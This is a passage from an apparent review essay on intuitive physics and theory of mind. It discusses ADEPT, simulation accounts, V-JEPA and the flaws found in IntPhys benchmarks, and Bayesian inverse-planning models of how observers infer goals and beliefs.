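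A physics engine then predicts where each object will go, including behind a screen. ADEPT tracks the scene with a particle filter, which gives more weight to guesses that match the next frame. An ordinary engine would give an impossible event a probability close to zero, and the model would lose track of the scene when one occurred. ADEPT therefore allows any object to appear, vanish or change velocity for no reason, with a very low probability. If a cube disappears behind a screen, ADEPT can produce a high surprise score, infer that the cube is gone, and keep tracking the scene.

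The researchers trained ADEPT's vision on 1,000 videos of moving objects, without collisions or impossible events. They then tested ADEPT on 1,512 videos in eight scenarios adapted mainly from infant experiments. ADEPT gave the impossible event the higher surprise score in 79 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best of three networks without built-in objects or physics, trained on the same videos, scored 63 per cent. But that network scored higher than ADEPT on the longer version of the rotating-screen test, with 84 per cent to ADEPT's 73.

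Such totals can be misleading if a model's error comes from something other than the violation. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) therefore measures the error only at the places and times where the violation is visible. ADEPT was not tested this way, but in the examples Smith and colleagues plotted, its surprise rose sharply when an object appeared from nowhere or a screen passed through an object.

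One of ADEPT's failures shows how much its performance depends on details outside the physics engine. A ball rolls behind a screen towards a wall, and when the screen comes down, the ball is on the far side of the wall. ADEPT often registered no surprise. It had predicted that the ball would be on the near side, only a short distance away, and treated the difference as a small error in its vision. It measured that distance in a straight line and took no account of the wall.

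ADEPT's design is a version of the core knowledge hypothesis, since its builders supplied knowledge of objects and physics and left only vision to be learned. The comparison with humans doesn't test that hypothesis about infants, because the participants were 60 adults who rated how surprising they found 64 of the videos. ADEPT came close to their performance in six of the eight scenarios. The summary of the paper's NeurIPS (2019) reviews included a request for more justification of using adults when the motivation came from infants. The comparison with the other networks used only 1,000 training videos, so it shows that built-in knowledge helps when there is little data to learn from, but doesn't rule out that a network could learn the same knowledge from more data.

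### Errors that counting cannot produce

A theory of simulation should predict people's mistakes as well as their successes. Noise can explain why people misjudge a delicately balanced tower, but it can't explain every mistake. *Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2020) looked for a mistake that simulation could not produce.

Sixty people watched short clips in which a pink ball fell towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew across the scene. Each clip stopped before the two could meet. People saw the same scene at two separate points in the experiment. One time, they estimated how likely the pink ball was to end up on the grass. The other time, they estimated how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the pink ball *and* the pink ball would end up on the grass. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it requires the first. Yet people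 gave it an average probability of 45 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the first. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

Someone who counts the outcomes of simulations shouldn't make this mistake. If the pink ball lands on the grass in four runs out of ten, it can't land there after a collision in more than four. A person who runs new simulations for each question might by chance judge the landing with a collision more likely, but these errors should cancel out over many people and scenes. But on average, 72 per cent of the participants made the error.

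Two further experiments made it less likely that people had just misread the question. The difference stayed at about 7 points with 180 new participants and three different wordings. It also appeared in three new kinds of scene, ranging from 4 to 10 points. One was a still picture of a tower, in which the extra condition was that a certain block was heavy. But *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports that some physical tasks don't seem to produce the error.

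The same group had already tested whether people keep track of all the objects in a simulation. In *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning* (2019), 100 people saw an unstable tower of ten blocks and four pictures of fallen blocks, and had to choose which picture showed the result of the tower's collapse. The other three pictures were impossible, for example because a block was missing. The original tower stayed on the screen throughout. On average, people chose correctly in only 6.3 of 14 trials; guessing would give 3.5. Even when the wrong pictures lacked three of the ten blocks, people were right only 69 per cent of the time.

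If a physics engine lost three blocks halfway through a collapse, it couldn't predict where the rest would land. But a person may simulate the fall well enough to say that the tower will collapse and still be unable to compare the result with a picture block by block. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues consider this possibility, but doubt that someone could simulate all the blocks and then be unable to answer a question about one of them.

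### Rules and partial knowledge

Davis and Marcus argue that simulation is both too weak and too strong as a theory of naive physics. It is too weak because people often draw conclusions that a simulation could reach only with a lot of computation, or not at all. If someone shuts several objects in a box and shakes it, everyone knows the objects are still inside. A simulation would have to calculate every collision, which gets harder with each added object. The same conclusion follows immediately from the rule that things in a closed container stay there.

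The rule also works when important information is missing. People know that an eel in a closed tank will stay there, even if they don't know how eels swim. To work this out by simulation, they would have to invent many possible ways for an eel to swim and simulate each one. People can also tell, before they have chosen a new dining table, that they won't be able to carry it home on a bicycle.

Supporters of simulation have found some evidence for such rules. Kevin Smith and colleagues asked people to predict which of two targets a bouncing ball would reach first, and a noisy simulation fitted their answers in most cases. But when every possible path led to the same target first, people knew the answer much sooner than the simulation predicted.

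The theory is too strong because it predicts that people should succeed at tasks they often fail. The physics of a balance beam is a simple part of the physics of block towers, and a beam can occur in a randomly built tower. Yet people make systematic errors about balance beams, and Davis and Marcus find that the uncertainty in Battaglia and colleagues' model can't account for these errors. They also quote the psychologist Rebecca Lawson, an experienced diver who once jumped into a harbour carrying three people's lead weight belts and was surprised to sink. She knew the belts were heavy, so misperception doesn't explain her mistake.

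Defenders reply that many of these errors depend on how researchers ask the question. When asked how the weight of a swinging pendulum would fall if the string were cut, people draw the path very badly, but they are much better at placing a bucket to catch it. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* similarly contrasts people's skill at stacking dishes with their trouble explaining how gravity works. An engine that guides action may not be available for drawing or explaining. Davis and Marcus think this makes the theory hard to test, because it doesn't specify in advance which tasks will use the engine. Their objection is fair, since a defender could otherwise explain away any failure by saying that people weren't using the engine for that task.

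### Simulating less, or not at all

A better answer is to propose specifically when and how people simulate. Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, suggest that people move only the relevant parts of a scene forward in time. This could produce the conjunction fallacy. A person asked only whether the pink ball will land on the grass may leave out the cannonball and imagine the ball dropping into the hole. The second question mentions the cannonball, so she includes it and imagines it knocking the ball onto the grass. Each answer may be consistent with its own simulations, but the two sets of simulations leave out different things. The researchers report an excellent fit to people's judgements.

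Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman found in 2024 that people can track only one moving object in imagination. This independently supports partial simulation, which leaves out most of the scene, but it makes it hard to believe that people follow ten falling blocks at once. If they simulate a tower at all, they may treat it as a single object or follow one block that looks likely to slip.

Alternatively, people may simulate until it takes too much mental effort and then use a rule. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*, tested this with pictures of cups containing marbles. In 54 conditions, 42 students estimated how far each cup would have to tilt before a marble fell out. They overestimated small angles and underestimated large ones. A noisy simulation made the same overestimates but not the underestimates. A *heuristic*, or rule of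 thumb, calculated the angle as a weighted sum of the cup's shape, the marbles' shape and size, and how full the cup was. It made the same underestimates but not the overestimates. A model that simulated up to a certain angle and used the heuristic beyond it matched people's estimates better than either method alone.

Li and colleagues fitted the weights of the heuristic to the correct angles, not to people's answers, so the fitting couldn't build people's errors into it. But they chose the switching point to match the answers, which gives the combined model an advantage. They also inferred the length of each simulation from the angle instead of measuring how long people took. And people tend to shift their estimates of many quantities towards the middle of the range, which could explain part of the pattern without a switch. Measuring response times would be a good test. If people simulate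 small tilts, they should take longer as the angle increases, until they switch to the heuristic and their response times stop rising.

Researchers have moved towards such mixtures. The OECS lists hybrid models from 2023 and 2025 that combine simulation with heuristics or more abstract reasoning, but reports no strong consensus on which framework is right. Davis and Marcus also accept that simulation plays a role, but expect it to be a small part of a larger system. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much physical reasoning depends on the simulation engine, and what determines when the mind uses it.

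### How far the evidence goes

The tower experiments support the claim that a game engine, given the scene with suitable noise, is enough to produce adults' average judgements about blocks. ADEPT extends this to video and impossible events, but less accurately. Neither model shows how infants could *acquire* naive physics, because the builders of both models supplied the physics.

The evidence that people actually run simulations is weaker, partly because most of it consists of their final answers, and simulating a fall in small steps gives the same answer as using a formula. The source of the noise is also uncertain. *A stochastic world model on gravity for stability inference* proposes that people represent the direction of gravity as slightly variable, but a comment published with it points out that uncertainty about wind or bumps could produce the same judgements. Battaglia and colleagues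 had also found that uncertainty about positions and uncertainty about forces affected their model in similar ways.

Older studies offer more direct evidence about process. In 1996, Daniel Schwartz and John Black asked people whether a knob on one gear would meet a groove on another when the gears turned. People who pictured the gears turning should take longer for larger rotations, while people who compared distances along the rims should not. The response times largely matched this prediction, and realistic drawings encouraged people to picture the motion. But when Mary Hegarty recorded the eye movements of people reasoning about diagrams of pulleys, the people seemed to follow the chain of causes one piece at a time. A physics engine simulating falling blocks must update all the blocks together, because each one affects the others. It is therefore plausible that people mentally simulate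 some simple, short events, but not that naive physics in general works this way.

A claim about mechanism needs evidence from the brain. *Life and Understanding* asks what would make the physics engine brain-like even if it matched people perfectly, given that it runs on a library of routines written for computers. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* argues that people have a mental resource specifically for physical reasoning, but says it might work by simulation or by a set of general rules. Brain-imaging studies have found activity that reflects whether a scene is physically stable, but both a simulation and a set of rules would need to represent stability. A simulation must also pass through states that correspond to successive moments of the event, so recordings would support the engine much more strongly if they showed the brain representing a tower's intermediate positions,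 in order, before the person answered.

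## Naive physics learned from video

To test whether naive physics can be learned from experience, researchers train a network on video, without the built-in physics of the tower model and ADEPT, and test its predictions. One argument for core knowledge is that infants couldn't have learned so much about objects so early. That argument would fail if a network trained on about as much video as a young infant sees learned that hidden objects persist.

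Such a test needs many matched videos. In 2018, Ronan Riochet, Dupoux and others released IntPhys, a collection of simple computer-generated scenes in sets of four clips. Two clips in each set are possible. In one set, for example, one possible clip shows a single ball before and after a screen hides it, and the other shows two balls. The researchers made the two impossible clips by joining the beginning of each possible clip to the end of the other, so that one ball turns into two or two turn into one. Every beginning and every ending therefore occurs in both a possible and an impossible clip, so a network whose error rose with the number of balls would be right only half the time.

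In 2022, Luis Piloto and three colleagues presented PLATO, a network that learned from video how objects move. They also gave it *masks*, which mark the pixels that belong to each object. PLATO could therefore show that a learner that already divides a scene into objects can learn how they behave, but not that a learner can also discover the objects.

### Predicting descriptions instead of pixels

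Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested a network that receives no masks. V-JEPA, which Meta developed, learns by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos:

1. The training program takes 16 frames covering about three seconds and cuts them into 1,568 small blocks, each 16 pixels square and two frames deep. It hides several large regions of the picture for the whole clip.
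2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors.
3. A second encoder receives the complete clip and turns all of it into vectors.
4. A third network, the predictor, uses the vectors of the visible blocks to predict the vectors that the second encoder gave to the hidden ones. Training reduces the difference between the two.

V-JEPA predicts learned vectors instead of pixels. A network that predicts the pixels in a video of a tree in the wind must predict the position of every leaf. V-JEPA's vectors can omit such unpredictable details and keep what it can predict, such as the presence of a tree.

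This freedom creates a risk. If both encoders gave every block the same vector, the predictions would be perfect and useless. To make this less likely, the training program doesn't adjust the second encoder to reduce the error. Its weights slowly follow those of the first:

new weights = *α* × old weights + (1 − *α*) × first encoder's weights

where *α* is just below 1.

To test V-JEPA, Garrido and colleagues gave it the first few frames of a short stretch of video and had it predict the vectors of the frames that followed. The surprise score was the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual vectors. They moved along the video two frames at a time and averaged the scores. For each pair of possible and impossible videos, they counted V-JEPA as correct if the impossible one had the higher average.

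V-JEPA was right on 98 per cent of the pairs in IntPhys. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP, a larger set of simulated scenes, and 62 per cent on InfLevel, which uses films of real objects. A pixel-predicting network and two language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks.

These averages hide large differences between physical properties. Five smaller V-JEPA networks, analysed in more detail, averaged 98 per cent on support in GRASP, compared with 58 per cent for untrained networks, and 71 per cent on object permanence, compared with 54. They showed no significant gain on colour constancy, solidity or collision. They also showed no significant gain on gravity or solidity in InfLevel, but that test was unfair to them because an earlier film shows what the objects are like, and V-JEPA can process only three or four seconds of video at a time.

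The researchers also varied the training videos. Their largest source contained about 15 years of online tutorials, such as cooking lessons. When trained on only 128 hours of it, less time than a three-month-old has been awake, V-JEPA still scored above 70 per cent on every property in IntPhys. However, each training run processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the network went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times.

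### Choosing how far back the network looks

For most of these tests, Garrido and colleagues tried several values for the number of frames V-JEPA received before it had to predict, and reported the best one for each property. They disclosed this and described the results as the best performance each system could achieve.

Reporting only the best of several scores raises the result even if the network has learned nothing. GRASP has about 250 pairs per property, so someone who guessed their way through them five times and reported only the best attempt would score about 54 per cent on average. The effect on V-JEPA is probably smaller, because neighbouring values give similar results. Garrido and colleagues also chose the best score for every other system they tested, which makes the comparison between systems fairer but doesn't correct the scores. The procedure also differs from an infant's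 situation, since no experimenter adjusts her memory to the property being tested.

Garrido and colleagues report that fixing the number of frames at two made little difference to V-JEPA. But *Time-JEPA* (2026) also fixed the number at two and reports only 50.7 per cent on GRASP for the original V-JEPA. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025), which followed Garrido and colleagues' protocol, reports 67 and 73 per cent for two sizes of the network. The protocols differ in other ways, such as how they compute the error. Because the score ranges from chance to 73 per cent depending on how it is measured, it is weak evidence that the network has learned a principle.

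### The flaw in IntPhys

Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, found that a program that does not represent objects could score 99.8 per cent on IntPhys. This casts doubt on the 98 per cent, which had seemed much more secure. Dupoux co-wrote this paper, IntPhys and the V-JEPA study.

The flaw comes from how the impossible clips were made. The rendering software adds faint noise, one or two shades of grey out of 255, which differs between any two possible clips. An impossible clip joins parts of two possible clips, so its noise changes at the join. The program finds the first frame at which the two clips in a pair differ, and picks as impossible the one whose motionless background changes more. If the join happens behind a screen, the noise changes seconds before the screen falls and reveals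 the violation.

Villar-Corrales and colleagues repaired the clips by copying pixels from the possible clip into the impossible one wherever the two were nearly identical. On the repaired clips, three sizes of V-JEPA 2, the network's successor, scored between 58 and 69 per cent. The best of them scored 83 per cent on continuity and 72 per cent on object permanence, but only 53 per cent on shape constancy. The researchers' own network scored 71 per cent overall. With 6,480 pairs, guessing would almost always give between 49 and 51 per cent, so these networks learned something from video that helps them detect violations, though far less than one would infer from the score of 98 per cent.

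They did not retest the original V-JEPA, but they argue that the flaw would explain the near-perfect scores reported on IntPhys. The flaw also casts doubt on two other findings. Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA equalled or outperformed people on IntPhys, but people can't see a change of one shade of grey. They also used IntPhys to show that 128 hours of video were enough, so someone needs to repeat that experiment on the repaired clips.

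Untrained networks had scored about 51 per cent on IntPhys, so their results did not reveal the problem. A network probably has to learn to predict a still background before a faint change in it can raise the prediction error. A control with random weights can therefore miss a flaw that shows up only with a trained network.

### What the error responds to

Even without a faulty join, a high prediction error may have little to do with physics. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) used scenes of a falling ball to separate prediction error from physics. The ball fell towards a solid platform in half of the scenes and towards an opening in the other half. In each case it either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is possible only on the platform, and continuing to fall is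 possible only through the opening.

A network that had learned about solidity and support should have a higher error when the ball falls through the platform or stops in mid-air. V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error whenever the ball stopped, whether on the platform or in mid-air. If the researchers had tested only the opening, they could have concluded that the network had learned that unsupported objects fall, and testing only the platform would have suggested it had learned that balls pass through solid objects.

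Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, mirrored the videos in GRASP and IntPhys, turned them upside down, and played them backwards. A mirror image of a possible event is still possible, but an upside-down or backward video can violate gravity or inertia. All three changes preserve low-level statistics of the motion. On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise score rose for the upside-down and backward videos but not for the mirror images, as it should if the network had learned about gravity. On IntPhys, it rose only for the mirror images.

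Another approach is to check where in the picture the error arises. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* does this for a V-JEPA network partway through training on BabyView, the collection of children's head-camera footage. The test used 150 pairs of videos that Piloto and colleagues had made for PLATO. The researchers calculated the error once over the whole picture and once only where the violation was visible.

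| | Correct where the violation is | Wrong where the violation is |
|---|---|---|
| Correct over the whole picture | 47 pairs | 19 pairs |
| Wrong over the whole picture | 24 pairs | 60 pairs |

The two measures disagreed on 43 pairs (28.7 per cent). The network got 66 pairs right by the usual measure, but on 19 of them the extra error came from somewhere other than the violation. The usual measure also missed 24 pairs in which the error did rise in the right place. This network was right on fewer than half of the pairs by either measure, but the problem isn't limited to weak networks. When only error at the violation counted, the continuity score of a V-JEPA trained on SAYCam, the older head-camera collection, fell from about 80 to 54 per cent. The score of a larger network trained on internet video rose from about 68 to 73 per cent.

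In one IntPhys pair, three of the four networks had a higher error for the possible event than for the impossible one at the place where the violation occurred. The researchers suggest that a moving object in the possible video was harder to predict than its absence in the impossible one.

### A harder test

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder set of 1,416 videos covering permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure). The scenes look realistic, and objects sometimes go out of view because the camera turns away, as they do when a person turns her head. In one group of videos, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should hit it and change course. Otherwise, it should roll straight on. The two impossible videos swap these outcomes.

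People judged the videos one at a time, and the majority verdict of three people was right 96 per cent of the time. On a separate part of the collection, whose answers remain secret, it was right 92 per cent of the time. The best system in 2025, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5 per cent.

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, asked whether the problem was the kind of video. Internet clips are edited and mostly filmed by adults, while infants see long, continuous scenes from low down and often choose what to look at. The researchers trained V-JEPA on the 472 hours of SAYCam footage and compared it on IntPhys 2 with three other networks:

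| Network | Training video | Score |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's cameras | 0.50 |
| V-JEPA 2 | over 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 0.52 |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | children's cameras | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 0.54 |

Villar-Corrales and colleagues calculate that guessing on the main part of IntPhys 2 would usually give a score between about 0.46 and 0.54. None of the four networks clearly did better than that, so their order is meaningless. For the same reason, these results cannot show whether training on children's footage works better than training on internet video.

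The SAYCam network may also have had too little training. According to *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, the released version had processed only about 260 hours of clips, less than one pass through the footage. Garrido and colleagues had trained their network on the equivalent of 30 years of video. Su and colleagues' results show that the SAYCam network did not learn enough from children's footage to pass IntPhys 2, but not that the footage lacks the necessary information.

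There is better evidence that such footage can teach a network some naive physics. Aw and colleagues tested their network, which learns by predicting one frame from another, on pictures of a hand moving one or two objects. Given the first frame and the hand's new position, it had to predict where the objects would be a moment later. For instance, if the hand pulls away the lower of two objects, the upper one should move. The network was right nearly every time in almost all categories, and did about as well when trained on 132 hours of video from a single child. V-JEPA 2 also did well when trained on internet video, but not when trained on the children's footage.

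This test is much easier than IntPhys 2. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the first frame was, so a rough guess in the right direction could pass. The events were also too short to test object permanence, because the network remembers only one earlier frame. But the contrast with V-JEPA 2 suggests that what a network learns from a child's experience depends heavily on how it learns.

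### Where models stand in late 2026

Networks that rely on their own prediction error have not improved on IntPhys 2. Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested three sizes of V-JEPA 2, one version of its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, and several networks of their own, and all scored between 47 and 54 per cent. Large general-purpose models, which judge each video without seeing its partner, do much better. GPT-6 Astra scores 77.4 per cent and Gemini-4 Argon 74.6, though even the higher score is almost 20 points below that of people. We can learn little about infants from these models' success, since they learn from enormous amounts of text, much of which describes how objects behave.

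The highest score on IntPhys 2 comes from networks trained only on still pictures. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) used four such networks to turn each frame of a video into a vector. They measured how jerkily the vector moved from frame to frame and, in each pair of videos, treated the one with the jerkier movement as impossible. Individually, the networks were right on 59 to 62 per cent of the pairs. A majority vote raised this to 77.5 per cent, and relying on whichever network gave the most extreme result raised it to 93.3 per cent.

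That last figure is surprisingly high. If four networks are each right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, at least one will be right on 97 per cent of the pairs. To reach 93 per cent, the rule must pick a correct network on almost every pair where there is one.

Whatever the reason for this result, it shows that a system can score close to human level on IntPhys 2 without anything like an expectation about objects. Internò and colleagues do not claim that their networks represent physics. Their measures give the same result when a video plays backwards, so a ball that falls off a table and a ball that leaps up onto it would count as equally plausible.

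Conversely, a network may contain information that doesn't affect its prediction error. Researchers test for this with a *probe*, a small program trained on labelled examples to tell possible from impossible videos using the network's internal vectors. Hristov and colleagues' simple probe was right about 58 per cent of the time with V-JEPA 2 and no better than chance with a pixel-predicting network. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that a more powerful probe, which could compare moments in time, scored 78 per cent with V-JEPA 2 and 76 per cent with VideoMAE, which also predicts pixels. This casts some doubt on Garrido and colleagues' view that predicting vectors instead of pixels is the key to learning physics. But a probe learns from labels, which infants don't get, so its success can't show that the network used the information in its own predictions.

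### Built-in machinery and built-in knowledge

Garrido and colleagues concluded that naive physics doesn't require "hardwired *core knowledge*". Even if a later network firmly established this by passing a valid test, researchers would still need to ask what its designers had built in.

Aw and colleagues distinguish innate *learning machinery*, such as a network's structure and the task it trains on, from innate *content*, such as the concept of an object. V-JEPA has plenty of innate machinery. Its designers gave each block of video a position in height, width and time, so the network doesn't have to learn that video has these dimensions. They hid the same regions throughout a clip, so the network can't fill in a region by copying it from an earlier frame. They also trained it to predict vectors instead of pixels, which favours features stable enough to predict. None of these choices builds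 in the concept of an object, but all of them could make objects easier to discover.

V-JEPA could refute the claim that a learner needs innate content about objects, but not the claim that it needs special innate machinery. The core knowledge hypothesis is also broader than the view that Garrido and colleagues reject, because it allows for systems that develop very early without being innate. An infant who learned object permanence in her first ten weeks would be consistent with it.

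A successful network would also show only that naive physics can be learned, and infants may still be born with it. Similarly, Nolfi and Lund's robot found its bearings without a cognitive map, but rats may still have one. Garrido and colleagues limit their claim accordingly in one place, where they write that core knowledge is unnecessary "for deep learning systems". To find out what is innate, researchers need to study newborns, or animals whose experience they can control. Garrido and colleagues cite such work on newly hatched chicks, which form stable representations of the first objects they see, and no result from a network could explain away that finding.

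The networks' failures don't prove that the knowledge is innate either, since another design might succeed, but their pattern is suggestive. The networks have done worst on solidity, which infants show signs of expecting at about two and a half months, as early as any of these abilities. V-JEPA showed no significant gain on it in GRASP, and all the networks that Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested were near chance on it in IntPhys 2. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions and similar interactions may be too rare in the training videos. If so, adding videos of objects bumping into each other should improve the networks' performance on solidity. If it doesn't, the case for some built-in help becomes stronger.

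### What to change next

A longer memory is not enough to solve IntPhys 2. Lack of memory could have explained V-JEPA's poor performance, because it processes only a few seconds at a time and IntPhys 2 hides objects for longer. Villar-Corrales and colleagues therefore trained a network that can use the last 64 seconds. Its predictions about a scene were 8 per cent more accurate if it had seen the scene before, even after 48 seconds of unrelated footage, which shows that it does use the longer memory. But it scored 49 per cent on IntPhys 2.

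A fair next step would be to train networks on more footage from children, up to the amount an infant could see in her first year. At eleven waking hours a day, that is about 4,000 hours, many times more than SAYCam recorded from any one child. If a network learned object permanence from 4,000 hours, looking would be enough for a one-year-old to learn it. But infants show signs of it at three and a half months, after perhaps a quarter of that time, so a network that needed the full year would lack something that infants have. If networks still fail after 4,000 hours, more footage is unlikely to help, because V-JEPA 2 gained little from over a million hours.

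Su and colleagues suspect that the missing ingredient is action. When an infant turns her head, the whole scene shifts, and information about her own movement helps her distinguish it from the movement of objects. BabyView includes recordings of head movement, so researchers could train a network on the same footage twice, once with the true movements and once with movements taken from other moments. If only the true movements helped, that would show the link between moving and seeing carries information about objects. The test would have to look at where the error arises, because Hristov and colleagues found that networks that account for actions also respond strongly to irrelevant changes in colour.

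Head movement is still a small part of action. A child who pushes a cup against a wall feels it stop, but neither SAYCam nor BabyView records touch. Researchers would need a robot or a simulated infant to supply that data. Adding another sense doesn't necessarily help. On the repaired IntPhys clips, a version of Villar-Corrales and colleagues' network trained on video alone scored 68 per cent, while one trained on video and sound scored 66. If touch did teach a robot about solidity, this would show that the knowledge can be learned. But it wouldn't explain well how infants first acquire it, because at two and a half months they can hardly reach for an object.

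Researchers could also put some of the disputed knowledge back by training two copies of a network on the same children's footage and giving only one of them object masks like those Piloto and colleagues gave PLATO. If only that copy learned about permanence and solidity, the hard part would be discovering objects, not learning how they behave. If both copies failed, masks would not be enough, and researchers could next add some of the physics built into ADEPT.

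## Naive psychology as inference from actions to goals and beliefs

To make sense of a person's movements, an observer has to infer what the person wants and believes, neither of which is visible. A hungry student, for example, may walk past a food truck, look round the corner of a building and come back. Physics can predict the path of a rolling ball but is little help in predicting the student's. Psychologists often call the ability to make these inferences *theory of mind*. The best-developed working models of it use *inverse planning*. Planning goes from a goal to actions, as when a navigation program finds the quickest route to a station. Inverse planning uses the route someone took to infer where she was probably going.

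### From steps to goals

An inverse-planning model assumes that an agent acts roughly rationally and so tends to take short routes to its goal. The model calculates how likely the agent's steps would be under each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to turn these likelihoods into a probability for each goal.

Suppose an agent stands halfway between goal A on the left and goal B on the right, and an observer considers both goals equally likely. A step towards the agent's goal has a value of +1, and a step away from it has a value of −1. If the agent always took the best step, a single step would reveal its goal, but the observer could never explain a step in the wrong direction. Modellers therefore make better steps more likely, not certain:

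P(step) ∝ e^(*β* × value)

The number *β* expresses how reliably the agent picks the better step. If *β* is 1, an agent that wants A steps towards A with probability

e^1 / (e^1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.88

An agent that wants B steps towards A with probability 0.12. Because the two goals were equally likely at the start, one step towards A gives it a probability of 0.88. Two steps give it

0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.98

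If *β* is 0.5, one step gives A a probability of only 0.73. If *β* is 0, the agent moves at random, and an observer learns nothing from its steps.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared models of this kind with people's judgements. In the models, the value of a step depended on the length of the remaining route to the goal, including any detour around walls. Sixteen people watched an "alien", drawn as a small circle, move through simple mazes with three possible goals. The animation paused at certain points, and people rated how likely each goal was.

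In some mazes, the alien had to get past a wall, and the quickest way to goal B was through a gap in it. When the alien went round the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its latest steps fit both goals equally well. They seem to have considered what the alien would have done if it had wanted B.

The models differ most when an agent changes direction. Suppose the agent between A and B takes two steps towards A and then one towards B:

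- If the model assumes a fixed goal, it treats the last step as a slip and still gives A a probability of 0.88.
- If a simple rule considers only the latest step, it gives A 0.12.
- If the model assumes that the agent has, say, a 25 per cent chance of choosing afresh between the goals after each step, it gives A 0.43. It now favours B slightly, but the earlier steps still count.

Another version allowed for a stop on the way, such as posting a letter before going home. In a second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The models' answers correlated with people's average judgements as follows:

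| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Fixed goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model with a changing goal fitted best, but the simple rule came close because an agent's latest step usually points towards its goal. Much of the evidence for inverse planning therefore comes from the minority of cases where their predictions differ. For example, when the alien avoided the gap, the simple rule predicted about equal ratings for A and B, but people rated them differently.

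### Beliefs, desires and food trucks

The alien could see the whole maze, so it never had a false belief. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) extended the model to agents who can have false beliefs.

In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best, even though the Mexican truck never appeared, and that he had probably believed it was behind the building.

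An observer can't infer the student's belief and his desire separately. Suppose that Korean food is worth 5 to him and Mexican food 10, and that he likes Lebanese food least. Walking to the far spot costs him 2, and walking back costs another 2. If he thinks that the Mexican truck is there with probability *p*, going to look is worth on average

*p* × (10 − 2) + (1 − *p*) × (5 − 4) = 1 + 7*p*

Stopping at the Korean truck is worth 5, so it makes sense to look only if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If Mexican food is worth 20 to him, *p* only needs to be above about 24 per cent. The same walk can therefore reflect either a fairly confident belief or a strong desire for Mexican food.

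The model considers many combinations of beliefs and desires and calculates how well each one explains the path. For a single action, the calculation is

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

The last factor is the prior. The other three describe how the agent gets from the situation to an action. The agent sees whatever is in its line of sight, updates its beliefs, and then tends to choose the action with the best expected result.

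In the first experiment, 16 people watched 73 such scenes and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed at the start. In the second, 176 people saw an agent's path but not the three food carts he was choosing between. They knew which food he preferred and had to work out where each cart was.

Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three rivals. One assumed that the agent always knows where the trucks are. Another assumed that walking costs nothing. The third had no mental states at all, and predicted people's answers from cues such as whether the agent moved towards a truck. These are the correlations with people's judgements:

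| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement cues did as well as the full model on beliefs, which counts against the claim that people must reason about minds to make these judgements. But the cues did worst of all on desires. They also needed ten weights fitted to people's answers in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second, where they still fell far short of the full model. The full model used the same account of how agents see, think and act in both.

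The correlation of 0.91 for desires is less impressive than it looks. The 73 scenes fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck, or checking the far spot and coming back. People's ratings of desire hardly varied within a type, and once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenes no longer correlated with people's ratings. They had also left out five scenes in which the agent's behaviour did not fit the assumption of rationality, so the experiment shows little about how people interpret behaviour that seems irrational.

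The model is a proposal at Marr's computational level, so it doesn't claim that people follow the same steps as the program. The program updates all combinations of belief and desire together, but a person might first guess what the student believed, infer his desires from his path, and then use those desires to revise the guess. The model also doesn't assume that people are rational, only that observers expect them to be. Baker and colleagues suggest this expectation may be why psychologists' demonstrations of irrational behaviour are so surprising.

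### What infants expect of agents

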